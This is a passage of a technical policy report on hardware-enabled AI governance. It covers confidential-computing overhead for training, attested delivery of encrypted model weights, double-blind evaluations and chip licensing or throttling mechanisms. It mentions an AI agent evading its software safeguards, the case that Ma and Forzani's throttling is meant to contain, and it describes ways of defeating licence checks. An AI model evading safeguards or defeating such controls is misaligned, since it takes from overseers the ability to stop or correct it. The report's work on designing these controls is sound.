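Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic in hardware. Asad and Grunseid, whose inference tests the previous section describes, also trained two models on their server with eight B200s. One was a dense model, which uses all of its 41 billion parameters for every token. The other was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its roughly 43 billion parameters for each token.

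| Model and number format | Seconds per step without confidential computing | With it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dense, 16-bit** | 13.95 | 15.8 | 13% |
| **Dense, 8-bit (FP8)** | 14.5 | 18.0 | 24% |
| **Mixture of experts** | 2.16 | 2.40 | 11% |

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole increase to encrypted traffic between the GPUs, since the arithmetic was no slower. In a separate test on four B200s, encryption reduced the speed of an all-reduce from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second and raised the delay for a very short message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Confidential mode also blocks a feature that lets Nvidia's switches send one GPU's data to several others at once.

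Developers use FP8 because GPUs can multiply 8-bit numbers faster. Asad and Grunseid say this speed explains FP8's larger loss of 24%, because communication becomes a bigger share of a shorter step. But in their own test, the 8-bit step was slightly longer than the 16-bit one even without confidential computing, so developers would have no reason to choose FP8 for that run either way. Their explanation could still be right for runs in which FP8 does save time, but the loss in those runs might be larger or smaller than 24%.

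It would be wrong to conclude that Nvidia reduced the slowdown from 41.6 times to 13% in one generation of chips, because the two studies differ in almost everything:

| | Lee and colleagues | Asad and Grunseid |
|---|---|---|
| **GPUs** | Up to eight emulated H100 enclaves | Eight B200s in real confidential mode |
| **Encryption between GPUs** | The researchers' own code, competing with the training for the GPU | Built into the hardware |
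| **Largest model** | 1.5 billion parameters | About 43 billion |
| **Division of work** | Every GPU has the whole model | Every GPU has a share of each layer, or some of the experts |
| **Time per step without encryption** | 0.2 to 0.8 seconds on two GPUs | 2.16 to 14.5 seconds |

The hardware encryption surely helped, but how the work is divided among GPUs also matters a great deal. Lee and colleagues tried a different method on two GPUs, in which each stores only part of GPT-2-XL's weights and fetches the rest when needed. With the same home-made encryption, this slowed training by 21%, compared with 62% for their best data-parallel setting.

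Some developers can afford a loss of 11% to 13%. On a $1 billion training run, 13% is about $130 million, which a company might pay if it rents its GPUs and fears that the cloud operator could steal the weights. A developer that trains in its own data centre has much less reason to pay, unless a regulator requires attested training.

One server is often enough for fine-tuning. Asad and Grunseid measured a speed of about 550 trillion operations per second on each GPU. At that speed, fine-tuning the dense model on 100 million tokens would take about 93 minutes in confidential mode and 82 minutes without it. If someone built a tool like AICert for these GPUs, it could therefore certify fine-tuning for models far larger than TinyLlama.

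A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take the same server 72 years. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 293 such servers in confidential mode or 257 without it, assuming that connecting them did not slow them down. Asad and Grunseid did not measure that slowdown.

### Between one server and the next

Servers in a training cluster normally exchange gradients using GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read a GPU's memory directly. *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains that this avoids copying data through the CPU's memory, which can become a bottleneck on links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second.

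Nvidia's confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA. The network card is outside the enclave, so a GPU that let it read gradients directly would be giving them to an untrusted device. The gradients have to take a longer route instead:

1. The GPU encrypts them and puts them in a bounce buffer, the shared memory that the previous section described.
2. The confidential virtual machine on the CPU decrypts them.
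3. Software in the virtual machine encrypts them again for the network, because other people may control the cables and switches.
4. The receiving server's CPU decrypts them, encrypts them for its own GPU, and passes them on through another bounce buffer.

The link between the CPU and the GPU is the likely bottleneck. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. The rate is limited because only about one CPU core can do the encryption for a given GPU at any time. Adding threads did not help, and with 16 threads, transfers to the GPU slowed to 5.4 gigabytes per second. A server with eight GPUs can move more in total, because each GPU can have its own core.

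The 41-billion-parameter model can be used to estimate how much this would slow down a large run. At two bytes per gradient, its gradients take up 82 gigabytes. With the model split across eight GPUs, each GPU has 10.25 gigabytes to exchange with its counterparts in the other servers. In a large ring, it sends about twice that, or 20.5 gigabytes. An ordinary 400-gigabit-per-second network link carries 50 gigabytes per second.

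| | Without confidential computing | With it |
|---|---|---|
| **Training step on one server (measured)** | 13.95 s | 15.8 s |
| **Exchange between servers (estimated)** | 0.4 s at 50 GB/s | 2.05 s at 10 GB/s |
| **Total if nothing overlaps** | 14.4 s | 17.9 s |

On this estimate, confidential computing would make each step about 24% longer instead of 13%, so a run that normally takes 90 days would take about 112. The figure might stay near 13% if the GPUs could calculate while they exchanged gradients, as they usually can in ordinary training. But in another test, Asad and Grunseid measured only 3.5 gigabytes per second on the same link. At that speed, the exchange would take 5.9 seconds and each step would be about 51% longer. The estimate excludes any delay from the extra encryption for the network.

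A developer could reduce the added time by exchanging gradients less often. If the servers exchanged them once every 50 steps, even the 5.9 seconds would add only about 0.1 seconds to the average step. Ansari reports that start-ups have used methods like this to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. It is less clear whether such methods work equally well for the largest models.

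### Letting the network card into the enclave

The proposed fix is the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), a standard that lets a device such as a GPU read an enclave's private memory directly. Nvidia plans to use it to remove the bounce buffer on Blackwell. A companion feature, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), encrypts the PCIe connection in hardware, so the encryption no longer depends on a single processor core.

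For training on many servers, the network card would also have to be part of the enclave. It could then fetch gradients directly from the GPU's memory again, but the custodian or developer would also have to trust the card and its firmware.

Every component on the route has to support the change. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that this includes any PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPU, which has to let the encrypted traffic through. A data centre could therefore have suitable GPUs and still be unable to use TDISP because a cheaper part doesn't support it. Asad and Grunseid, whose system did not yet support TDISP, describe faster transfers between servers as future work.

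The gradients would still need protection on the network. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports Nvidia's claim that its networking software can encrypt traffic across Vera Rubin racks at up to 800 gigabits per second. At that speed, which is 100 gigabytes per second, the 20.5 gigabytes in the estimate would take 0.2 seconds to send. An enclave could reach this full speed only if its GPUs could send gradients directly to the network card.

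Larger enclaves would also help. If one enclave held all 72 GPUs of a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, many exchanges that would otherwise cross the network between eight-GPU servers could stay inside the rack. Even if the rack's GPUs were no faster than B200s, 33 racks could replace the 293 servers. The racks would still have to exchange gradients with one another.

In June 2026, Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, announced a conference talk on the company's "multi-node solution" for confidential computing. Their summary gives no training speeds. In October, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, Nvidia introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which protects models on whole servers that a developer rents, without dividing them into virtual machines. It also extended support to the Grace Blackwell NVL72, an earlier rack with 72 GPUs. Nvidia advertises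 "near-native performance" for its racks and says they protect training data, but its product page gives no measurements of training. Until someone publishes speeds for a run across many racks, the slowdown can only be estimated, as above.

### Thousands of machines to check and repair

A cluster of 293 servers would produce about 2,600 attestation reports, one for each confidential virtual machine and one for each GPU. A computer can check that many signatures quickly, but showing that the machines belong together is harder.

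Suppose a developer has to prove to a regulator that it trained a model only on genuine GPUs in confidential mode. In a relay attack, it could forward the regulator's challenge to a genuine GPU in another building, return that GPU's report, and train on an altered machine. To prevent this, the regulator needs evidence that the GPU that signed the report is the one connected to the rest of the cluster. AIGovTool solved a small version of this problem by tying one encrypted connection to one report. In a cluster, every connection that carries gradients needs the same protection.

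Nertney and Gilson list several problems that the industry still has to solve, including inconsistent implementations by different manufacturers, gaps in the standards for attestation policies, and the difficulty of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system. A large training run would combine many such systems.

Confidential mode also makes slow or faulty machines harder to diagnose. In synchronous training, every GPU waits for the slowest one, so engineers need to find that GPU quickly. They normally use a profiler, which records how long each calculation takes. According to Nvidia, firewalls block such tools in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid were able to run Nvidia's profiler, but it automatically disabled its tracing of GPU work. The GPU timers that programs normally rely on also sometimes returned negative durations. Wrong timings can affect speed directly, because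 some software times several versions of a calculation to choose the fastest, and may choose a slower one by mistake.

Engineers can still measure how long each step takes from outside the GPU. They could also look for faults by running unimportant data on a few machines in Nvidia's developer mode, but some faults appear only when thousands of GPUs run together.

Asad and Grunseid found that after a test, a GPU in confidential mode sometimes stayed in a bad state until they rebooted the system. It appeared fully busy but worked more slowly. In one early test, this produced an apparent performance loss of 16% on a workload whose true loss was 2%. They regard this as a benchmarking problem, not a normal overhead of confidential computing. In a large training run, though, one server left in that state could slow down all the others.

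Servers also fail. If we assume that each of the 293 servers fails once every three years, the cluster would have a failure about every four days, or about 24 in a 90-day run. After each one, the developer would have to start a replacement, attest it, and load the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. If confidential mode added ten minutes to each recovery and the whole cluster had to wait, the run would lose four hours, or about 0.2% of its time. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation and start-up take, but the delay would have to be far longer than ten minutes to slow the run as much as encrypting the gradients does.

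Each fault may put more hardware out of use than it would without enclaves. NVIDIA requires all the GPUs on a server to be in confidential mode, and if an enclave uses several GPUs, they must all belong to one virtual machine. The operator of an eight-GPU server therefore probably can't leave out one faulty GPU and continue with the other seven.

A GPU's session keys do not survive a reset, so the training software has to encrypt each checkpoint with a key that outlasts any one machine. When a server fails, a service outside the cluster has to release that key to the replacement server after attestation. If the service is down at that point, the replacement cannot read the checkpoint, and all the other servers may have to wait.

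## Delivering model weights to machines the developer does not control

A service that releases keys only after attestation can also control a finished model on someone else's machine. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, sets out a general design for this. The design covers models that run in a rented cloud or in a customer's own building. It assumes that an attacker may control everything outside the enclave, including the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights.

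### The loader, the key service and the build

The central program, a loader, runs inside an enclave. It decrypts the weights, loads the model onto the AI chips and passes it prompts. Ordinary programs outside the enclave start the loader and relay its messages. The loader file contains no secrets, because anyone who has it can inspect its contents. The encrypted weights arrive separately, so one loader can run many models.

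A key service holds the decryption key for the weights and gives it only to a loader that passes attestation. The build environment turns the loader's source code into the program that the hardware measures.

The enclave also has to include the accelerators (GPUs and other AI chips), some of which have an enclave of their own. In the strictest arrangement, only the accelerator can obtain the key that decrypts the weights, and the CPU forwards data it cannot read. Nvidia's GPUs normally use a less strict arrangement, in which an enclave on the CPU decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the GPU.

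If an accelerator lacks these features, the designer can attach it to the CPU's enclave and have the hardware or the hypervisor block all other access to it. The weights then travel unencrypted from the CPU to the accelerator, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is not completely secure.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes plans of this second kind for the company's own servers, because some accelerators did not yet fully support confidential computing. A small loader runs in a separate virtual machine and accepts only programs that a build server has signed after several engineers reviewed the code. Most of the software stays outside the loader, where engineers can change it often without endangering the weights. Anthropic called this early research. The plan would rely on Anthropic's cloud providers to secure the buildings and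 the hypervisors, so it would help against hackers and dishonest employees but not against a borrower that ran the hypervisor itself.

### From encrypted file to first answer

Suppose a custodian delivers a 70-gigabyte model to a bank that runs its own servers. Under the general design, the delivery could go like this:

1. **Build.** The custodian and the bank both read the loader's source code, build it separately and confirm that they get identical files.
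2. **Encryption.** The custodian encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves its key service. It sends the bank both encrypted files.
3. **Launch.** The bank starts the loader in an enclave, and the hardware measures it.
4. **Request.** The loader creates a new key pair. It sends the key service an attestation report that includes the public key, together with the encrypted data key.
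5. **Release.** The key service checks the report, decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the loader's public key and sends it back.
6. **Loading.** The loader decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator.
7. **Prompt.** A program on an employee's computer checks the loader's attestation and encrypts a question so that only the loader can read it.
8. **Answer.** The model answers, and the loader encrypts the answer for the employee.

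The bank and the custodian each build the loader, which protects them both. A loader built only by the custodian could contain a hidden function that copied the bank's prompts, and one built only by the bank could copy the weights. Comparing the two files works only if the same source code always produces the same file, which takes some care to arrange. Otherwise the parties can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or agree on a build that a third party has vouched for.

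With two layers of keys, the key service handles a few dozen bytes instead of 70 gigabytes. The size of the weights is also a problem because a cipher can safely encrypt only a limited amount of data with each key. AES-GCM, a standard cipher that Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention, can encrypt at most about 68.7 gigabytes in one message, so the custodian would have to split even this model into pieces.

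### Who controls the keys and the builds

The custodian can put the key service in one of three places:

| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **The cloud company's key service** | It may already support rules about enclaves | The cloud company, or anyone who takes over the custodian's account, can get around those rules |
| **A machine the custodian owns** | The cloud company has no control over it | The custodian has to build it securely and check attestation reports correctly |
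| **Inside the enclave** | The key never leaves protected memory | Many enclaves have no permanent storage, so a restart can destroy the key |

The first option is the most convenient. But a thief who got into the custodian's administrator account at Amazon could find the encrypted weights, edit the key's policy and decrypt the weights without attacking an enclave. An employee with permission to edit the policy could do the same.

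Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the third option is effectively required for the top two of RAND's five security levels for model weights, the two meant to withstand state-sponsored thieves. The option suits a lease less well, because the borrower could block the custodian's order to stop, and a key service in the borrower's building could then go on approving requests. A custodian that wants an off-switch therefore has a reason to keep the key service, or some other source of permission, on its own premises.

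Old versions of the loader are another danger. If a version has a bug that exposes the weights and the key service still accepts its measurement, the borrower can start that version, pass attestation without forging anything, and exploit the bug. The custodian has to remove each faulty version from the approved list, much as Google revokes the credentials of servers that boot an outdated kernel.

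Bugs can also come from third-party code. The loader needs software for network connections and for running the model, and the machine outside the enclave can send that software any malicious message. Attackers can also target the build tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk that showed a build process fetching enclave tools over an unencrypted connection, so attackers on the network could have replaced them.

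The key service cannot control unencrypted copies of the weights. The custodian's training servers and backups may hold some, and an insider who can read them does not need a key. For the most dangerous models, the custodian could destroy the readable copies after encryption, or train the model inside an enclave so that its own staff never have a readable copy. Training inside an enclave would be slower and make repairs harder, as described in the previous section.

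### Gemini on a customer's premises

Google already sells a product of this type. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reports that Google released its Gemini models in August 2025 for use in customers' own data centres. The first version was air-gapped (not connected to outside networks), and a connected version was in preview.

Hecht, writing for Nvidia in *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud*, says confidential computing keeps others from viewing the customer's prompts and keeps unauthorised people from accessing or altering the model. Google Cloud also promises protection for both "model weights and prompt data in use" in its *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*.

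Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* explains that the customer runs Gemini on hardware it buys and maintains, while Google supplies and manages the software. Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* specifies one Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, down to the part numbers. Different firmware produces different measurements, so a fixed configuration probably keeps Google's list of approved measurements short. The customer gives Google the machine's service tags, and a Google technician installs the software.

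The model runs in confidential virtual machines, and the documentation lists only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. The H200 is a Hopper GPU, and Hopper GPUs do not encrypt the traffic between them. If Google splits the model across several GPUs, a customer who tapped those connections could see intermediate results, though not necessarily the weights. A Blackwell version, which could close this gap, was in preview in April 2026, according to Buck's *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI*.

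The connected version has an off-switch for the model that works by expiry. Google Cloud describes a "heartbeat", in which the customer's server and Google repeatedly exchange attestation. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 minutes, the confidential virtual machines shut down until it resumes. An accidental outage that long stops the model just as a deliberate disconnection does, as with AIGovTool.

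The air-gapped version of Gemini runs without a connection to Google. In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), Dave Driggers, head of the reseller Cirrascale, says that the weights exist only in memory that empties when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the confidential computing, the machine shuts down, records a marker and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. To get a new version of the model, the customer either connects the server to Google briefly or swaps it for another server.

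These are the seller's claims, and they don't explain how the model is restored after a power cut. If the server can reload it without outside help, it must have both an encrypted copy and a way to obtain the key, so switching the server off would not end the customer's access. Otherwise, every power cut requires a connection to Google or an on-site visit.

Google also plans to offer Gemini on Google Cloud Dedicated, a cloud that local partners operate, mainly for European customers. According to a Taiwanese news report, *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026), the partner can keep this cloud running for up to 12 months without a connection to Google and can block software updates. Google had not announced a launch date for Gemini there by November 2026.

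| Deployment | Who operates it | How long it can run cut off from Google |
|---|---|---|
| **Connected server** | The customer, with software Google manages | 30 minutes |
| **Air-gapped server** | The customer or a reseller | No published limit |
| **Google Cloud Dedicated** | A local partner | Up to 12 months for the cloud as a whole |

Many customers for the last two want to be independent of Google, which a short heartbeat would prevent. A government afraid of losing access in a political dispute will prefer the 12 months, while a custodian afraid of misuse will prefer the 30 minutes.

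### Revoking the key to a model that is already running

Revoking a key stops the key service from releasing it but does not affect a model that has already loaded, because the decrypted weights are in the enclave's memory and the loader does not need the key again. Pattern Labs and Anthropic rely on this when they suggest keeping the key service for especially risky models offline except when a loader has to decrypt the weights.

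If the custodian revokes the bank's key, a restart would normally end the bank's access. But the bank controls the power supply and has no reason to restart the server, which might keep answering questions for months if its power is reliable.

The custodian can stop a loaded model only if it built a second check into the approved software before delivery. The loader could request permission at intervals and erase the weights if none arrives. With Google's 30-minute limit, a model whose permissions stopped at noon would shut down at about 12:30. If the server generated 2,000 tokens a second, the customer could get another 3.6 million tokens in that time.

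How easily the timer can be disabled also depends on where it runs. A customer cannot remove a timer from measured software inside the confidential virtual machine without failing attestation. If the timer is in the software that manages the virtual machine from outside, someone with full control of the server might be able to disable it. Google Cloud does not specify which program carries out the shutdown.

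Revoking access does not recover stolen files. A thief who has copied the encrypted weights can wait for the old key to leak or for someone to break the cipher. Encrypting the weights again with a new key protects only new copies. If anyone has extracted the weights in readable form, the key service cannot control that copy.

### Private Cloud Compute protects the user instead

Apple uses much the same tools in Private Cloud Compute, which it launched in 2024 for requests too demanding for the models on an iPhone. The system protects the user's data from Apple. It doesn't need to protect the model from an outside operator, because Apple supplies the model and runs the servers itself. *OpenPcc* (2026) points out that the provider of an ordinary AI service can read all the prompts because it controls both the hardware and the software.

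With Private Cloud Compute, the iPhone checks the server's attestation, as the custodian's key service does in a lease, and then encrypts the request so that only an approved server can read it. Phone owners cannot review the server software, so Apple publishes the measurement of each release in a public log that it cannot change undetected, and lets researchers inspect the software. The phone sends data only to servers whose measurements are in the log. This arrangement does not limit what the user does with the model.

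Most comparable products also put the user's privacy first. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced that Google's Private AI Compute service would gain protected long-term memory. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's cloud offers a language model inside a confidential virtual machine, with a public list of the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. The Canadian developer Cohere sells Model Vault Encrypted, which also uses confidential virtual machines. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates a chance of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private clouds by mid-2027.

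### Hiding the weights and the prompts together

One enclave can hide the weights from the borrower and the prompts from the custodian, because it combines them only inside its protected memory. Cryptography could in theory do this without trusted hardware, by computing on data that stay encrypted. But Chrapek and colleagues report that this can be up to 10,000 times slower. At that speed, an answer that normally takes one second would take nearly three hours.

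In August 2026, Google announced a trial of the combination for safety testing. Usually, either testers must send their questions to the developer, which might then train its model on them, or the developer must hand over its weights. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe a setup where the testers could not see Gemini's weights and Google could not see the prompts. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the technical report, reports that the trial ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an H100 enclave on Google's cloud.

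According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers were AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Each side used OpenMined's software to submit and approve the code that would run. In 2024, an earlier trial by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

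The Google trial tested the protection of prompts more severely than the protection of weights. Google owned the weights and kept the machine in its own data centre, so the testers never had a chance to attack the hardware. The testers had to trust an enclave on that machine to keep their prompts from Google.

The two kinds of secrecy conflict when the custodian wants to watch for misuse. A custodian that cannot see the prompts has to rely on a classifier inside the enclave and cannot review the classifier's mistakes (see the discussion of AIGovTool). Anthropic suggests that a loader might one day run the model only with a signature from a safety classifier.

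The classifier could warn the custodian, but the user would consider this a leak. A user who can inspect the loader's source code will find the channel, so both sides have to agree in advance on what it may carry. Google's connected product has at least one outside check. The Google Cloud firewall rules include a connection to a "recitation check service", which presumably looks for answers that repeat existing text. Google does not say what the server sends, though it tells customers that all their data stays on their premises.

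Cohere's *Security Model* warns that an observer of encrypted traffic can still see the timing and size of messages and which model the customer is calling. A custodian that carries the traffic could therefore notice if a customer's usage suddenly grew a hundredfold. It would learn nothing from an air-gapped server, which sends it no traffic.

Because the developer cannot see how an air-gapped server is used, it also has a harder time stopping a customer from training its own model on the leased model's answers. At 2,000 tokens a second, such a server would produce about 5 billion tokens in 30 days. Cirrascale offers a flat price per server, according to VentureBeat, so a customer could generate those tokens at no extra charge.

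Anthropic also mentions limiting how fast data can leave a server that holds readable weights. This would work better against theft of the weights than against copying the model through its answers. At roughly four bytes per token, 2,000 tokens a second come to 8 kilobytes, so a limit of 10 kilobytes a second would not interfere with normal use. A hacker who broke into the loader would need 81 days to send out 70 gigabytes at that speed, but the borrower could still collect 5 billion tokens in 30 days. A token budget in the loader could reduce that number, but it would also restrict a bank that needs 5 billion tokens to process its own documents.

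## Chips that stop without a current licence

A chip licence could stop even a leaked copy of a model from running, when no key service can control that copy. Since January 2024, researchers have worked out in some detail how a chip might enforce such a licence.

### A security module on every chip

In January 2024, CNAS proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would let the chip operate only if its firmware and software were genuine and up to date. Where a government required it, the chip would also need a current operating licence. If someone found a flaw in the licensing code, the manufacturer could release a corrected version, and the firmware check would stop chips still running the old one.

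CNAS estimated that leading chip firms could build this with 18 months to four years of work. The main difficulty is making the module withstand a hostile owner, and the next section covers the three levels of hostility CNAS distinguishes. CNAS suggested starting with a firmware update for exported chips, then making later chips tamper-evident and eventually tamper-resistant. In December 2024, it recommended that the government encourage firms to do the work by funding research and exempting chips with agreed security features from new export restrictions.

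Kulp and colleagues at RAND also examined the idea in 2024, under the name "offline licensing". As Ansari describes their scheme, a GPU whose licence expired would drop to 1% of its normal performance, so 10,000 unlicensed GPUs would do the work of 100 licensed ones. Kulp and colleagues compared the scheme to Intel On Demand, through which Intel's customers pay to unlock features already built into their processors.

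The RAND researchers also noted that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power use, and that a licence could set a maximum for each. Ansari thinks using these counters would be the cheapest way to meter a chip but the weakest against a hostile owner, because firmware can access them and Nvidia designed them for debugging.

### A licence counted in clock cycles

Petrie (2024) set out the simplest version he could devise in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. The design might even work on chips already sold. It measures use in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, which every AI chip can count. Unlike Nvidia's mining limiter, it doesn't have to recognise what the chip is computing.

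Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. At 1.41 billion cycles per second, the speed of Nvidia's older A100, that would last about eight days. The process has six steps:

1. **Request.** The operator sends the regulator the chip's identity number and any information the regulator wants about the owner and the intended use. An email would do.
2. **Signature.** If the regulator approves, it writes a small file containing the chip's number, a licence number and an allowance of cycles, and signs it with its private key.
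3. **Check.** The chip verifies the signature with the regulator's public key, which is part of its firmware. It also checks that the licence is for this chip and has a higher number than any it has used before.
4. **Record.** The chip permanently stores the licence number and adds the cycles to its allowance.
5. **Use.** The allowance falls as the chip runs.
6. **Halt.** When the allowance reaches zero, the chip looks for another stored licence. If there isn't one, it requests a licence and does no more computing until it gets it.

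The licence check depends on verified boot, rollback protection and attestation. Without verified boot, the owner could install firmware that skips the check. Verified boot would still accept the manufacturer's older firmware, which has a valid signature but no licence check, so the chip also needs rollback protection, a counter that only goes up and sets the oldest firmware version the chip will run. On chips already sold, someone has to raise this counter after installing the new firmware, and a regulator would want attestation that they had done so.

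The third feature is memory that the owner can't rewrite. Otherwise, the owner could restore an earlier record of used licences and reuse the same licence indefinitely.

According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 has verified boot and rollback protection. Petrie infers that it must also have secure memory, but he couldn't tell how much is free. The chip might have to record licences by burning fuses, and perhaps only tens or hundreds are unused. With 100 spare fuses and a working life of five years, a chip could use one licence every 18 days on average. Restarts also use up licences, because the chip loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off. The shortage of fuses would push regulators towards longer licences, so a chip would take longer to stop after they decided not to renew its licence.

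Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number each time it starts and send it to the regulator to sign. The chip would then not need a record of old licences, but it couldn't restart until the regulator replied.

Petrie guessed that a firmware proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six.

### A refused renewal

Suppose a regulator licenses a chip for 30 days of continuous work, which is about 3.65 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles at the A100's speed. Ten days later, inspectors find that the operator has moved other chips to an undeclared site, and the regulator decides not to renew the licence.

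| Date | Event | Cycles left |
|---|---|---|
| **1 June** | The operator installs licence 12 | 3.65 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| **11 June** | The regulator refuses to issue licence 13 | 2.44 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| **21 June** | The chip is still working normally | 1.22 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| **1 July** | The chip halts | 0 |

The chip keeps working for 20 days after the decision. The operator could stretch that to 40 days by halving its clock speed, but the chip would do no more work in total. If the operator switched it off to save the allowance for later, the allowance would be lost.

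The operator could gain much more by stockpiling licences. If it already had licences 13 and 14, the chip could run until 30 August. To prevent this, Petrie suggests that regulators could demand attestation that a chip has used its last licence before they issue another. Applied strictly, this would leave an honest operator's chip idle before each renewal. Allowing one spare licence would avoid the gap but raise the longest possible delay from 30 days to 60.

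A power cut could be a bigger problem for an honest operator. If a site with 10,000 of these chips lost power, every chip would lose its allowance, and the site would need 10,000 unused licences before it could resume work.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

In the firmware design, one piece of code controls whether the chip may run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how an attacker might defeat verified boot by disturbing the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the firmware's signature. If the check wrongly passes, the chip starts with firmware that has no licence requirement.

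Petrie responded to such weaknesses in 2025 with the embedded off-switch, which includes the deadman's switch described in this report's first section. It spreads the licence check over thousands of independent security blocks. Each block controls a small but essential piece of the chip's ordinary work, such as part of its addition or a switch that sends data left or right. If any piece fails, the computation goes wrong. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

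Each block generates its own nonce and waits for a licence signed for that nonce. Old licences don't work with new nonces, so the block doesn't need to keep a record of them. The block contains the authoriser's public key but no secret, so scanning the chip would not help an attacker forge a licence.

Petrie claims that even 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5% of an H100. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that makes 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 per block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The share of the chip's area could differ, depending on how tightly engineers could pack and wire the blocks.

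Ansari considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget. Designers of payment-card chips add circuitry to detect voltage disturbances and to stop attackers from learning secrets through a chip's timing or power use. Petrie's main design has no secret to leak, so protecting secrets matters less here, but the blocks would still need to detect voltage disturbances. Even if each block needed five times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would make up 2.5% of the total, or the designer could use 2,000 blocks instead.

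Signing the licences may be harder than fitting the blocks. If each of a million chips had 10,000 blocks, and each block needed two licences a day, the authoriser would have to sign 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 per second. Many machines could manage this together, but they would all need access to signing keys, which would be safer locked away. Monthly licences would reduce the rate to under 4,000 per second.

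Petrie suggests including several types of block in case one has an unknown flaw. One type uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows, and each licence must contain the 50 bits specified in a random request. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most 5,000 of the bits and would still have to guess, on average, 25 of the next 50. There are about 34 million combinations of 25 bits, and trying them all at one guess per second would take about a year.

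### Slowing a chip by degrees

A licence could also control how fast a chip runs. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, looked for ways to slow down AI work in steps without disrupting everything else on the chip. They simulated a GPU resembling an A100, cycle by cycle, as it ran the matrix multiplications that a language model performs, and restricted different parts of its memory system to as little as an eighth of their normal capacity.

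Four restrictions worked well enough that the researchers designed circuits for them. Three of these affect the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that all the GPU's cores share. The table shows how much each restriction slows the GPU at the most severe setting, separately for reading a prompt and for writing the answer.

| Restriction | Loss when reading the prompt | Loss when writing the answer |
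|---|---|---|
| **Smaller cache** | 80% | 3% |
| **Longer cache delay** | 3% | 80% |
| **Fewer cache responses per second** | 66% | 19% |
| **Fewer simultaneous accesses to the cores' local memory** | 63% | 17% |

When the GPU reads a long prompt, it reuses the same data many times, so a smaller cache makes it fetch that data repeatedly from slower memory. Longer memory delays hardly matter in this phase because the GPU has plenty of other arithmetic to do while it waits. When it writes an answer, it does little arithmetic with each piece of data and spends much of its time waiting. Slowing both phases severely would require a combination of restrictions.

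The circuits would be small, with at most about 10,700 one-bit storage cells for any one restriction. Reducing the cache size took the longest to take effect, at about 80,000 clock cycles. Ma and Forzani give this as 50 milliseconds, but at the clock speed they state, it is about 57 microseconds.

Ma and Forzani also tested six other programs for graphics, scientific computing and similar work. All but one slowed down far less than the language model. The exception was a physics simulation that relied on the restricted local memory. Switching off cores slowed nearly everything. But the effect of the restrictions depends on how a program uses memory, not on whether it is AI, so a scientific program built on large matrix multiplications would presumably slow down as much as a language model. Ma and Forzani didn't test training or build a chip.

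An owner can also make up for a slowdown by adding hardware, since five chips at 20% speed do the work of one at full speed. Ma and Forzani are mainly concerned with an AI agent that evades its software safeguards on the machines it already has. Slowing those machines would give people time to investigate. Ma and Forzani leave open who or what would detect the problem. If the trigger were a signed message from outside, a hostile holder could block it. A designer could avoid this by making the chips run slowly by default and requiring a current licence for full speed, much as in the RAND scheme.

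### Who signs the licence

CNAS suggests that either the manufacturer or a regulator could issue licences. Petrie would rather not leave the decision to manufacturers, which might be reluctant to refuse a customer for fear of bad publicity. Manufacturers could still distribute the licences a regulator approved. Even then, they would have a great deal of power, because they sign the firmware and could release a version without the licence check.

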